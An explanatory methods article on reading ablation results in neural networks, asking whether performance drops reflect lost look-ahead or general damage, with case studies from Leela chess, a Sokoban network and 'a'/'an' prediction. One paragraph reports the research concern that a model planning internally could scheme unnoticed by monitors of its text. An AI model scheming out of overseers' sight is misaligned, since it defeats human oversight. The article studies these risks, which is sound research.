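# Telling lost look-ahead from general damage when parts of a neural network are ablated

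## What a drop in performance after an ablation can mean

A neural network that picks the next move in a game, or the next word in a sentence, may do so by matching the situation to patterns from its training. It may also look ahead, working out what could follow and choosing accordingly. Nobody programs look-ahead into such a network, so researchers who suspect it have to examine the network's internals. One common method is ablation, in which they disable part of the trained network, by setting its activity to zero or replacing it with something else, and run the network again without retraining it. If performance falls, the part mattered for something, but it is harder to find out what.

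Suppose a network solves 80% of a set of puzzles. A researcher ablates the component they think does the network's planning, and the network then solves 50%. The network may have lost an ability to look ahead, but at least three other explanations also fit these results.

The ablation may have weakened everything the network does. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that removing any set of components reduces a network's capacity, so performance should drop somewhat even when the components have nothing to do with the task. We call this generic capacity loss.

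The network may instead have lost a simpler skill that look-ahead depends on, such as reading the board or knowing how the pieces move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports units in a chess network that pass information between squares along the moves of one type of piece. The "knight" units seem to help the network work out what a knight could do after a future move. Jenner and colleagues think that such units probably serve many simpler functions too. An obvious candidate is working out what a knight attacks in the current position. Disabling the units would then impair the network's reading of the current board as well as its look-ahead.

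The last possibility is that the ablation disrupted the network by replacing the component's normal activity with values the rest of the network was not trained to handle. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, split the damage from an ablation into two parts. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the component carried. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the network treat one input as if it were another, or may conflict with the intact components' outputs and produce a state that never occurred in training. They estimate that spoofing accounts for most of the loss measured with the usual ablation methods. If so, a good share of the 30 lost points could be an artefact of the method.

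Other kinds of intervention have the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many standard techniques push a network's internal activity outside its natural range. This is often harmless, but the paper constructs cases in which the unnatural activity switches on a hidden pathway and the output still matches the researcher's hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) searched for such cases in ordinary language models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families, at most 0.8% of the successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity in individual units. In the newer Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of intervention on subject-verb agreement. These percentages don't apply to ablations, which are meant to remove something rather than produce a particular answer, but they suggest that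 the problem may be negligible in one network and serious in another.

Two further measurements help to tell the explanations apart. The researcher can ablate randomly chosen sets of components of the same size as the target set (size-matched random controls), and can test the damaged network on cases that need no look-ahead.

| What the ablation did | Random ablations of the same size | Cases that need no look-ahead |
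|---|---|---|
| Removed look-ahead | Much smaller loss | Little or no loss |
| Weakened every ability | Similar loss | Loss as well, though perhaps less on easy cases |
| Removed a skill that look-ahead also uses | Much smaller loss | Loss wherever the case calls on that skill |
| Fed the network unfamiliar activity | Often a loss too, if the replacement is of the same kind | Usually a loss, which shrinks with a gentler replacement |

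Suppose that ablating random sets of the same size leaves the hypothetical network at 77%. General weakening then explains very little of the fall to 50%. But if the targeted ablation also takes the network from 95% to 65% on easy puzzles, where the right move is plain from the current position, the loss of a basic skill is a better explanation than the loss of look-ahead. If the network had stayed at 94% on the easy puzzles, the look-ahead explanation would be much stronger, because the ablation would have caused a selective deficit, which is a loss that falls on cases needing look-ahead and largely spares comparable cases that don't.

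Real results are less clear than the table. The first row applies only if look-ahead sits in a small part of the network; if it is spread over most of the components, random ablations will damage it too. General damage can also look selective, because the network tends to fail hard puzzles first, and the puzzles that need look-ahead tend to be hard. Unfamiliar activity is difficult to tell from general weakening with these two measurements alone. The more useful test is to change the replacement value and see whether the drop in performance changes. Several causes can also contribute to the same drop. For example, three causes might each account for 10 of the 30 points.

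### Components, look-ahead and necessity

Here, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can disable separately. Components range from a single number to a group of several dozen units, so the size of the control set matters a lot.

Look-ahead is computation inside the network that represents possible future steps and uses them to choose the present one. Researchers can often read a future step off a network's internal activity with a probe, a small trained classifier, but this shows only that the information is there, not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, though nobody would say that the model plans them.

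Necessity is a weaker notion than either of these might suggest. A component is necessary when the intact network's performance depends on it under the conditions tested. The invented drop from 80% to 50% would show that the component is necessary for those puzzles under that method of ablation, but not what it computes. Li and Subramani make the general point that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task.

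### Look-ahead, search and apparent foresight

A chess player looks ahead by following a single line of play, such as "I give up the knight, the pawn takes it, my rook gives mate", and searches by working out several lines and picking the best. Jenner and colleagues claim only that their chess network looks ahead, and list search as something they did not test. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this in the same network, using 609 puzzles that offer an alternative line. Disturbing the squares that matter to one line often led the network to choose the other, which is decent evidence that it considers more than one line, though how it weighs them against each other is less clear. Using a probe, Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, but the probe was fairly inaccurate at that distance.

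The evidence on whether networks search when playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has shifted over time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating where they lead and selecting the one with the highest value. They found a plan inside their network and showed that editing it changed what the network did. They found little sign of search, but held this conclusion with low confidence. A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described two competing routes for one box, both active in the network at once, with the stronger suppressing the weaker. This comes close to the 2024 definition of search if the strength of a route's activity counts as its value, and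 they argue that this strength resembles a value.

An ablation experiment has to distinguish between following one line of moves and comparing two. A puzzle with one forced line can show that the network lost the ability to follow a line, but it provides little evidence about whether the network could ever compare two.

The word "planning" was already ambiguous. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, noted that many definitions refer to the mechanism, an explicit look-ahead with a model of the world, and not to the effect, which is foresight. They asked how to describe a network that had learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Their "behaviourist approach" was to judge planning by what the agent does. They proposed that an agent that plans should cope with new situations in a vast space of possible layouts, learn from relatively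 little data, and do better with more time to think. Their Sokoban network did well on all three. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) objected that this approach left the claim that the network plans imprecise.

The objection seems right here, because ablation is meant to investigate the mechanism, while the usual measurement, a score, measures only the result, which can be wrong even when the mechanism works. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found chess positions in which look-ahead ran normally but the network still played the wrong move because its last layers overrode the solution.

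Look-ahead also raises safety concerns. Some AI safety researchers use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning, and they worry that its goals could differ from the ones its training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues argued in 2025 that their Sokoban network is a benign example. Hanna and Ameisen raise a related concern about language models: a model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its text. A drop in score after an ablation isn't enough to show that a network plans, because general damage could also cause the drop.

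### The three test systems

The chess network comes from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a chess engine in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero. The full engine combines a neural network with a program that explores possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues used only the policy network, which takes one position and returns a probability for every legal move. Without the external search, any look-ahead has to happen inside a single pass through the network. The network still plays well. A bot that uses a slightly smaller Leela policy network, also without search, has earned ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well beyond most amateurs.

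Leela's policy network is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. A language model keeps a separate list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Leela keeps one for each of the board's 64 squares, so a researcher can ask what the network stores "on" a given square. Attention heads, 24 per layer and 360 in all, move information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes one number, called an attention entry, that sets how much the first square takes in from the second. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. Researchers can ablate a whole head or a single entry, and in some positions zeroing just one entry makes the correct move far less likely.

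The "lost skill" explanation can be hard to rule out for Leela because a fixed rule sets the score of every illegal move to minus infinity before the scores become probabilities. The network therefore cannot play an illegal move, even if the ablation has badly damaged its knowledge of the rules. It will play worse legal moves instead, which can look just like a failure to see ahead.

The Sokoban network, DRC(3,3), follows a design by Guez and colleagues. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid and can never pull them back, so one careless push may make the level unsolvable. The levels used here are 10 squares by 10, with four boxes. DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, and the two threes mean that the network has three layers and runs through them three times (three "ticks") before each action. Unlike Leela, it is recurrent, which means it carries a memory,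 the hidden state, from one action to the next. The hidden state has 32 channels in each layer, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the level. Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2025 that many of the 96 channels can be read directly. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. They call the channels that hold planned routes path channels, and ablating these reduces the number of levels solved far more than ablating the others.

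The network learned all this by trial and error, with no model of the game built in. Guez and colleagues reported that it solved 99% of the test levels in their easiest set, while a plain convolutional network, an ordinary image-processing design without the memory, solved 92%. Perhaps the plain network plans too, or perhaps most of those levels can be solved with good habits. We can't tell which from the solve rates. The effect of extra thinking time is more suggestive of planning. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that showing their own copy of DRC(3,3) the opening position for six additional steps before it had to act raised its success rate by 4.7%.

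The third system is a family of tasks in which a language model must choose between "a" and "an". English speakers choose by the first sound of the next word, not its spelling, so they say "a university" and "an hour". A language model writes from left to right, so it must choose the article before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen use prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". To produce "an" for the right reason, the model must in some way anticipate "accountant" internally. They call it forward planning when an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, and backward planning when the same representation also shapes the words leading up to it. The choice of article tests for backward planning. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information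 for Allomorph Selection?*, likewise conclude that models predict the next word and choose the article by that word's first sound.

Hanna and Ameisen ablate learned features rather than single neurons, because a neuron in a language model may respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. They get the features from transcoders, auxiliary networks that learn to reproduce the output of particular blocks of the model from a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any one input. Each number is a feature, and ideally it responds to one concept, such as accountancy. Setting the features for the expected noun to zero makes "an" less likely where "an" is correct. The features are part of the transcoder's description of the model, so ablating them is informative about the model only to the extent that the description is accurate.

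Studies disagree about how large a model must be before it anticipates the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models and found that only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose the correct article with any consistency. The two smallest always predicted "a", the much more common article. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models on questions and rhymes and found planning from 1 billion parameters upwards. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Maar and colleagues altered the model's internal activity at the end of the question and checked whether the answer and its article changed to match. A model could pass this test to some degree and still get many articles wrong without any intervention.

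## Choosing how to ablate and what to measure

The hypothetical network in the last section went from solving 80% of puzzles to solving 50%. The size and possible causes of such a drop depend partly on which value the researcher puts in place of the component's activity, how much of the network they disable at once, where in the code they do it, and how they score the result.

### The replacement value

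A(x) is a component's normal activity when the network runs on input x, and M(x; a) is the network's output on x when a researcher holds that component at the value a. The intact network's output is M(x; A(x)), or M(x) for short. Every ablation replaces A(x) with some other value, and the methods differ in where that value comes from.

| Method | Replacement for A(x) | Information removed | Distance from normal activity |
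|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Everything, including any constant part | Can be very large |
| Mean ablation | μ, the average of A(x′) over a dataset | Whatever varies between inputs | Usually small, but μ may be a value that never occurs |
| Resample ablation | A(x′) for a random other input x′ | Everything specific to x, with details of x′ put in its place | Normal for the component, but may clash with the rest of the network |
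| Activation patching | A(x̃), where x̃ is a slightly altered x | Only what differs between x and x̃ | Usually small |
| Optimal ablation | a\*, the constant a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)) | Whatever varies between inputs | Not always small, but the least harmful constant |

(In the last row, L is a loss that grows as the ablated network's output departs from the intact network's.)

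Zero ablation is the easiest to carry out, but a component's normal activity may be far from zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) shows how it differs from mean ablation by splitting a head's activity into two parts, A(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the mean and δ(x) varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only δ(x). The best future moves differ from one position to the next, so a component that represents them should do so mainly in δ(x). If zeroing a component does great harm and setting it to its mean does almost none, later layers probably depend on a constant offset, and the component is a poor candidate for look-ahead. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation, and treats a large effect only as evidence that a head is necessary when its activity is removed completely.

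Ablation methods differ in how far they move a component's activity. If the activity has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the typical (root-mean-square) displacement is √(μ² + σ²) for zero ablation, σ for mean ablation and √2·σ for resampling. With μ = 10 and σ = 1, these are about 10, 1 and 1.4. Resampling moves the component further than mean ablation does because both the old value and the new one vary. As expected, Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found that resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the twelve blocks they tested in an image classifier, and significantly less in none.

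Distance aside, the mean can be a value that the later layers have never received, such as 5 for a component that is always either 0 or 10. A resampled value avoids this problem but can be inconsistent with the rest of the network's activations. In the Sokoban network, for instance, a path channel copied from another level might hold a route that runs through a wall in the current one.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves a general version of this point, and its simplest case needs only two neurons. In that case, the neurons' normal joint activity fills a disc of radius r around the origin. One input puts them at (r, 0) and another at (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second input gives (r, r). That pair lies √2·r from the centre, outside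 the disc, so it never occurs in normal activity even though each value does.

Ablation can produce activations unlike those the later layers received in training, so training has not constrained how those layers respond. They may amplify the unusual values or be barely affected by them. If the layers are used for many tasks, any damage will also affect cases that need no look-ahead.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found signs of this in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier research had found that one attention head in the first layer helps by signalling that "John" has occurred twice. This head looked harmful when Zhang and Nanda disrupted the sentence by adding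 random noise to the repeated name, but not when they swapped in the other name. They suspect that the noise broke the head's normal working, though they call the evidence tentative.

Swapping one name for another is a form of activation patching, which avoids much of this trouble by taking the replacement activity from a similar input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activity from "The Louvre is in" removes the information about which landmark the sentence concerns, but keeps the information that the sentence is in English and concerns a location. Patching in activity from an Italian version would instead test where the model stores the language.

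For chess, the altered input has to change what look-ahead would find while changing little else. Jenner and colleagues generated many small random changes to each board, each affecting a single square or piece, and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the output of a smaller, weaker version of Leela. Such a change should affect look-ahead while leaving the output of shallow rules mostly the same. This is a clever way to preserve the network's basic reading of the board, but it assumes that the weaker network is a fair stand-in for shallow rules. The stronger network may also have learned more patterns, in which case some of the selected changes would test its knowledge of those patterns instead of look-ahead.

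Patching also can't remove anything the two inputs share, so if the same future move is best on both boards, the patch may leave the network's representation of that move untouched. What patching tests also depends on its direction. Putting altered activity into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting normal activity into an altered run tests whether it is enough to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these two tests can give different results. If a network needs both of two components, disabling either breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either component is enough on its own, disabling only one does nothing.

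Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to remove as much "spoofing" (harm from the replacement value itself) as a constant can. They start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent, with the network's weights frozen, until the ablated network's outputs are as close as possible to the intact network's. No other input-independent replacement gives a lower average loss. If g(a) is the average loss when the component is held at a, then zero ablation and mean ablation each give the value of g at one point, and resampling gives an average of g over many points. None of these can be lower than the minimum of g.

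The constant a\* also carries no information about the current input, so it deletes as much as zero, mean or resample ablation does. Any further loss under those methods must therefore come from the replacement value. Li and Janson measured the difference on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. So for a typical component on this task, spoofing accounted for at least two thirds of the loss under mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation. Spoofing affected patching too. When Li and Janson ablated many connections together, patching raised the loss more than optimal ablation did, although it removed less information.

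Optimal ablation, like mean ablation, depends on the inputs used to compute the constant. If all the prompts call for "an", the mean activity will still contain whatever they have in common, which could include the expectation of a vowel sound. The optimal constant could even push the model towards "an". Either ablation would then look harmless even if the component normally anticipates the noun. Adding an equal number of prompts that call for "a" largely removes the problem. In chess, the solutions should likewise vary widely across the positions in the dataset.

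Every replacement value has some flaw, so it is sensible to use more than one. Li and Subramani repeated their zero ablations of attention heads and larger blocks with mean values, and the drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.97. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) ablated five attention heads that matter for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 points with means, while accuracy on general tests fell by 1.0 point either way. Both methods mainly damaged maths, so the use of zeros can't explain that pattern.

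Agreement between ablation methods is more reassuring for some pairs of methods than for others. Zero ablation and mean ablation both substitute a constant, so they may disrupt later layers in similar ways. Two methods can also correlate highly even if one inflates every loss. In the image classifier, resampling and mean ablation ranked the twelve blocks almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.96), even though resampling did more damage. Such agreement supports the ranking of components better than the size of any one loss. Agreement between optimal ablation and patching is probably more informative, because a badly chosen constant and a badly chosen altered input are unlikely to produce the same error.

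### How much to ablate at once

A researcher can disable a whole layer, a head or channel within it, a single neuron, or one connection between two places. The attention heads in one layer of Leela's network probably serve many functions between them, so if the network plays badly without that layer, almost any explanation will fit. If ablating a single attention entry makes the network choose a bad move, the explanation has to involve information passing between the two squares that the entry links.

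Jenner and colleagues studied a head in which one entry often links the destination of the player's next move to the destination of the move after that. Zeroing this entry did more damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together. General weakening is an unlikely explanation, since the larger ablation should weaken the network more. The entry may still carry information about something other than a future move, but far fewer alternatives remain.

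Li and Subramani compared ablating whole heads and blocks with ablating individual neurons across six language tasks. For each task, they selected the parts of the model that seemed to matter most, then tested whether ablating them damaged performance on that task more than ablating the parts selected for other tasks. The extra damage was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points for whole heads and blocks, depending on how they selected the parts, and 29.4 or 26.8 points for individual neurons. Researchers who ablated only whole heads and blocks could therefore have found many "necessary" parts and learned little about any particular task.

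A drawback of ablating neurons rather than heads or blocks was that the important ones varied more between inputs. For a typical input, only about 4% of the important neurons also mattered for at least half of the task's inputs, compared with about 80 to 90% of the important heads and blocks. A small set of neurons may therefore explain how a network handles a few inputs but not the rest.

Narrow ablations can also miss abilities that several components share. When Kousar and Zia ablated the six attention blocks in their smallest image classifier one at a time, the accuracy losses added up to about 3 points. Ablating all six together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points. A negligible loss from ablating one component is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't look ahead, especially when other components could do the same work.

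Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse interventions and then narrowing down. Their last step is path patching, which changes what one component passes to one later component without changing what it passes to others. This can separate a direct effect on the output from an effect that runs through another component. An ablation can also be limited in time. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues removed only the information carried over from earlier steps.

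### Making sure the code ablates the right component

A coding error can spoil even a well-planned ablation. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found such an error in an existing program and measured its effect in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

Huang used two tasks with 200 examples each. In the copying task, the model reads four common words and then the first three again, for example "river chair green apple. river chair green", and has to continue with "apple". In the arithmetic task, it has to add two numbers between 1 and 20. Neither task is meant to involve look-ahead. Huang used copying to identify important heads, and arithmetic to check whether ablating those heads also affected performance on a different task.

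In GPT-2 small, each attention head produces 64 numbers for each token, and the attention block joins the outputs of its heads into a list of 768. The block then multiplies this list by a matrix called the output projection, which produces 768 new numbers, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. The program that Huang checked made the error of setting 64 consecutive numbers to zero after this multiplication, when each number already mixed the outputs of all the heads.

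A block with two heads, each producing one number, is enough to see the problem. Let the heads produce h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 5, and let the projection output their sum and their difference:

y₁ = h₁ + h₂ = 8

y₂ = h₁ − h₂ = −2

The correct way to ablate the first head is to set h₁ to zero before the projection, which gives (5, −5). Setting the first output to zero instead gives (0, −2), which wrongly removes the second head's contribution to y₁ and keeps the first head's contribution to y₂.

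In GPT-2 small, the two procedures gave almost unrelated results. The effects they measured on copying had a correlation of 0.057 across all 144 heads, and their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. Huang got much the same result in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, with a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap. A researcher using the faulty procedure would have seen real drops in performance and attributed them to the wrong heads.

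A similar mistake is possible when ablating a single attention entry, as in the chess experiments. The network gives each pair of squares a raw score, then converts the scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Setting a raw score to zero doesn't remove the connection, because e⁰ = 1 and the pair still receives some weight. To remove it, the researcher has to set either the weight itself to zero or the raw score to minus infinity. The second option also increases the remaining weights so that they still add up to 1.

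Tests can catch most errors of this kind. Huang's code checks that the ablation zeroes exactly the intended numbers, leaves their neighbours unchanged, and restores the original output when switched off. These tests can't determine whether zero was a good replacement value. Huang notes that zero ablation creates activity that never occurred in training, and did not repeat the experiment with mean or resampled values instead of zeros.

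### Choosing a measure

Accuracy, the share of puzzles solved or words predicted correctly, is the obvious measure and the one people ultimately care about, but it changes only when the network's first choice changes. An ablation can greatly lower the probability the network assigns to the right move without changing accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues measured the change in log odds instead. If the network gives the correct move probability p, the log odds are

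ln(p / (1 − p))

At p = 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and the log odds are 0. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1 and the log odds are about 2.9. Lowering the log odds by 1.5 multiplies the odds by e^(−1.5), or about 0.22. At 50%, this lowers the odds from 1 to 0.22 and the probability to 0.22/1.22, or 18%. At 95%, it lowers the odds from 19 to 4.2 and the probability only to 81%.

| Probability before | Probability after a loss of 1.5 | Points lost | Change in log probability |
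|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8 | −1.42 |
| 50% | 18% | 32 | −1.01 |
| 95% | 81% | 14 | −0.16 |
| 99% | 96% | 3 | −0.03 |

At 81%, the correct move must still be the network's first choice, because all the other moves share 19%. At 18%, another move may now be its first choice, depending on how the other 82% is divided.

The same loss of log odds can thus look very different on other scales, which can make an ablation seem selective when it isn't. Suppose an ablation lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.5 on every puzzle, and the intact network gives that move a probability of 50% on puzzles that need look-ahead and 95% on easy ones. The probability falls by 32 percentage points on the first group and 14 on the second. A researcher who looked only at probabilities might conclude that the ablation had mainly impaired look-ahead.

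Log odds are a natural scale for these networks because the networks give each move a score, called a logit, and convert the scores to probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. If the correct move has score s, its log odds equal s minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(score) over all the other moves. So a component that only adds 1.5 to the correct move's score adds exactly 1.5 to its log odds, however confident the network already is. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a score might raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

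Log probability, ln p, is a common alternative. It behaves almost exactly like log odds when p is small but flattens as p approaches 1, as the last column of the table shows. Huang used it, and the two tasks show what accuracy can miss at each end of the scale.

GPT-2 small got 0.0% of the arithmetic problems right. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so a researcher who used accuracy would find that no ablation harms arithmetic, and might wrongly call the harm to copying selective. The average log probability of the correct answer was −7.44, or a probability of about 1 in 1,700. This could still fall, and ablating the five heads most important for copying, one at a time, lowered it by about 0.27 on average.

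The model scored 99.5% on the copying task, even though it gave the right word a typical probability of only about 44% (an average log probability of −0.83). The right word usually came first because every other word had a much lower probability. Ablating one of the same five heads lowered the log probability by 0.41 on average, far more than ablating randomly chosen heads did. A drop of that size reduces a probability of 44% to about 29%, which may well leave the right word in first place.

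Log odds have no upper or lower limit, so a few extreme cases can dominate an average. If the probability on one puzzle falls from 99.99% to 1%, the log odds fall by 13.8, about as much as the total for nine puzzles that lose 1.5 each. It helps to report the distribution of losses across puzzles as well as the mean.

An ablation can also change a network's confidence without changing the order in which it ranks the moves. If it halves every score, for example, the order stays the same, but the top move becomes less probable. Kousar and Zia therefore also recorded the rank of the correct answer, which such rescaling doesn't affect. For most blocks, ablation and an equally large but scrambled disturbance had different effects on log probability but almost the same effect on rank. They concluded that the differences in log probability were mostly shifts in confidence. Ablating the last attention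 block raised the average probability of the correct class but lowered accuracy.

Calculating several measures takes little extra compute once the network has run. If both the log odds and the rank of the right move fall, the network has probably lost something it used to choose the move. If only the log odds fall, lower confidence is enough to explain the result.

### Checking for broken output

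A score alone does not show whether a network is answering wrongly or has stopped answering at all. Bair and colleagues found single attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose removal made the model stop answering. Removing one of these heads lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics by 81.3 points, twice the drop they saw on school maths problems after removing five specialised maths heads. By that number alone, the single head would look like the most important maths head in the network. But the ablated model often repeated one sentence of its working over and over. When asked to write various programs, it kept returning the same function for testing whether a number is prime, and on another set of programming problems it printed strings of backticks. On multiple-choice questions, it gave every option an extremely low probability.

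Reading a sample of the output is enough to catch failures like these. When the output is a single word, "a" or "an", the equivalent check is to add up the probabilities of the two articles. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that measures which compare two answers can improve when a model breaks. For example, on a prompt that calls for "an", a weak model might give "a" 90% and "an" 5%. After an ablation that wrecks the model, each gets 1%. The ratio of "a" to "an" has fallen from 18 to 1, so the ablation seems to have helped, although other words now get 98% of the probability.

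In Sokoban, a researcher can check for general damage by watching for an agent that keeps walking into a wall or never pushes a box. Chess is harder because the most obvious symptom would be illegal moves, and a rule gives those a score of minus infinity, so the network never plays them. The researcher has to read the scores before the network applies this rule and calculate how much probability illegal moves would have received without it. The intact network needs the same check, because if the rule was also in force during training, the network had little reason to learn low scores for illegal moves and may rate some of them highly even when undamaged. In that case, simple positions make a better test, since a network that no longer captures an undefended queen has lost more than its ability to look ahead.

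## Comparing with random ablations of the same size

Ablating the suspected planning component took the hypothetical network from 80% to 50%, while ablating random sets of the same size left it at 77% on average. Very different results could produce that average. If every random set left the network between 75% and 79%, the target's result is far outside their range. But if nine in ten sets left it at 80% and one in ten took it down to 50%, the average is still 77%, and one random set in ten causes as large a drop as the target. The comparison therefore requires the whole distribution of drops under random ablation, measured on components similar enough to the target to make it fair.

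### The procedure

A researcher who wants to test a set of, say, five attention heads can proceed as follows.

1. Split the test cases at random into two halves.
2. On one half, measure how much each head matters and choose the five with the largest losses as the target set.
3. Draw B random sets of five heads from a pool fixed in advance.
4. On the other half, ablate the target set and each of the random sets, with the same replacement value and the same measure of loss.
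5. Count the random sets that did at least as much damage as the target. Call this number k.

The split matters because the heads with the largest measured losses tend to be those whose losses noise has inflated. If a network has 144 heads and none of them affects the task, every measured loss is noise. The five largest will still average about 2.2 standard errors above zero, and on the same data they would exceed the losses from nearly every random set. On fresh data, the expected loss for those five heads is zero. If the researcher picked the target for some other reason, for instance because a probe could read future moves from it, this problem doesn't arise and the split is less important.

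The p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If the target is no different from a random set, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 sets, which are the B random sets and the target. The chance that it ranks in the top k + 1 is therefore (k + 1)/(B + 1). The 1 in the numerator counts the target itself. Without it, p would be 0 whenever the target ranked above every random set, but a finite number of draws can't show that no further draw could match the target.

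The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(B + 1). With three draws this is 0.25, however large the target's loss, because a set that matters no more than the random ones still has a one in four chance of ranking first. It takes 19 draws to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. A small pool of alternatives also limits the p-value. A single head in Leela's network can be compared with only 23 other heads in its layer, so a comparison within the layer can't give a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.04. With so few alternatives, it makes sense to ablate all of them.

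This kind of p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference. With 1,000 draws, a target gets p = 0.001 whether its loss is slightly larger than that of every random set or ten times larger. The p-value also doesn't show how much the result depends on the particular test cases. To estimate that, the researcher can resample the cases with replacement many times and recompute the target's loss each time, which gives a confidence interval.

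### Two control distributions in GPT-2 small

Huang followed this procedure on the copying task, using 100 examples to select the five heads and another 100 to test them. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed between the two halves (a rank correlation of 0.974), so chance probably had little effect on the selection. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets from all the heads and another 1,000 that matched the selected heads layer by layer.

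| Heads ablated | Mean loss (nats) | Range | Probability of the right word multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 | 0.66 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 | 0.97 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 | 0.95 |

(A nat is the unit of log probability when the logarithm is natural. The range is a 95% confidence interval for the selected heads and runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws for the random ones. A negative loss means that the ablation helped.)

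No random draw of either kind did as much damage as the selected heads, so p = 1/1,001 in both comparisons. The selected heads did about eight times as much damage as random heads from the same layers.

Three of the selected heads are in the network's first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. Each layer-matched draw took three of the other nine heads in the first layer and one of the other eleven in each of the remaining two. Matching raised the mean loss from 0.029 for the plain draws to 0.051. The true effect of matching is larger, because the plain draws could include selected heads, and about one in six did. The five selected heads account for roughly half of the summed loss from all 144 heads, and without them the plain mean would be about 0.015. Losing a head in the layers that matter for copying therefore does about three times as much damage as losing the average unselected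 head, whether or not that head does anything special.

Such overlap can distort the comparison between controls, as it does in DistilGPT2, the smaller relative of GPT-2. That model lost 0.586 nats when the five selected heads were ablated, 0.080 under the plain controls and 0.054 under the layer-matched controls. The plain figure is higher than the layer-matched one because the plain pool includes the selected heads, which are a larger share of DistilGPT2's 72 heads than of GPT-2's. Without them, the plain mean would be about 0.042. Leaving the selected heads in the pool makes the test stricter, which is the safer mistake, but it makes the two kinds of control hard to compare.

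Huang's program ablated the 144 heads one at a time, stored the losses, and averaged them for each set of five heads. The 2,000 random sets therefore needed no further runs of the network, and the whole analysis took a little over three minutes on an ordinary processor. Like any ablation of single components, this shortcut can miss an ability that several heads share. A researcher who suspects that several heads share look-ahead has to run the network separately for each random set, with all five heads ablated together.

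### What to match besides the number

Comparing ablations of the same size is fair only if the components are otherwise alike. The most obvious way they differ is in their position in the network. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied Falcon-H1-0.5B, a small language model in which every block has two parallel pathways. Removing one of the pathways from the first third of the blocks lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 56.8% to 25.5%. Removing the same pathway from the last third lowered it only to 53.8%. If a researcher suspected that an early group of components was involved in planning and drew controls from the whole network, the early group would look special because of its position.

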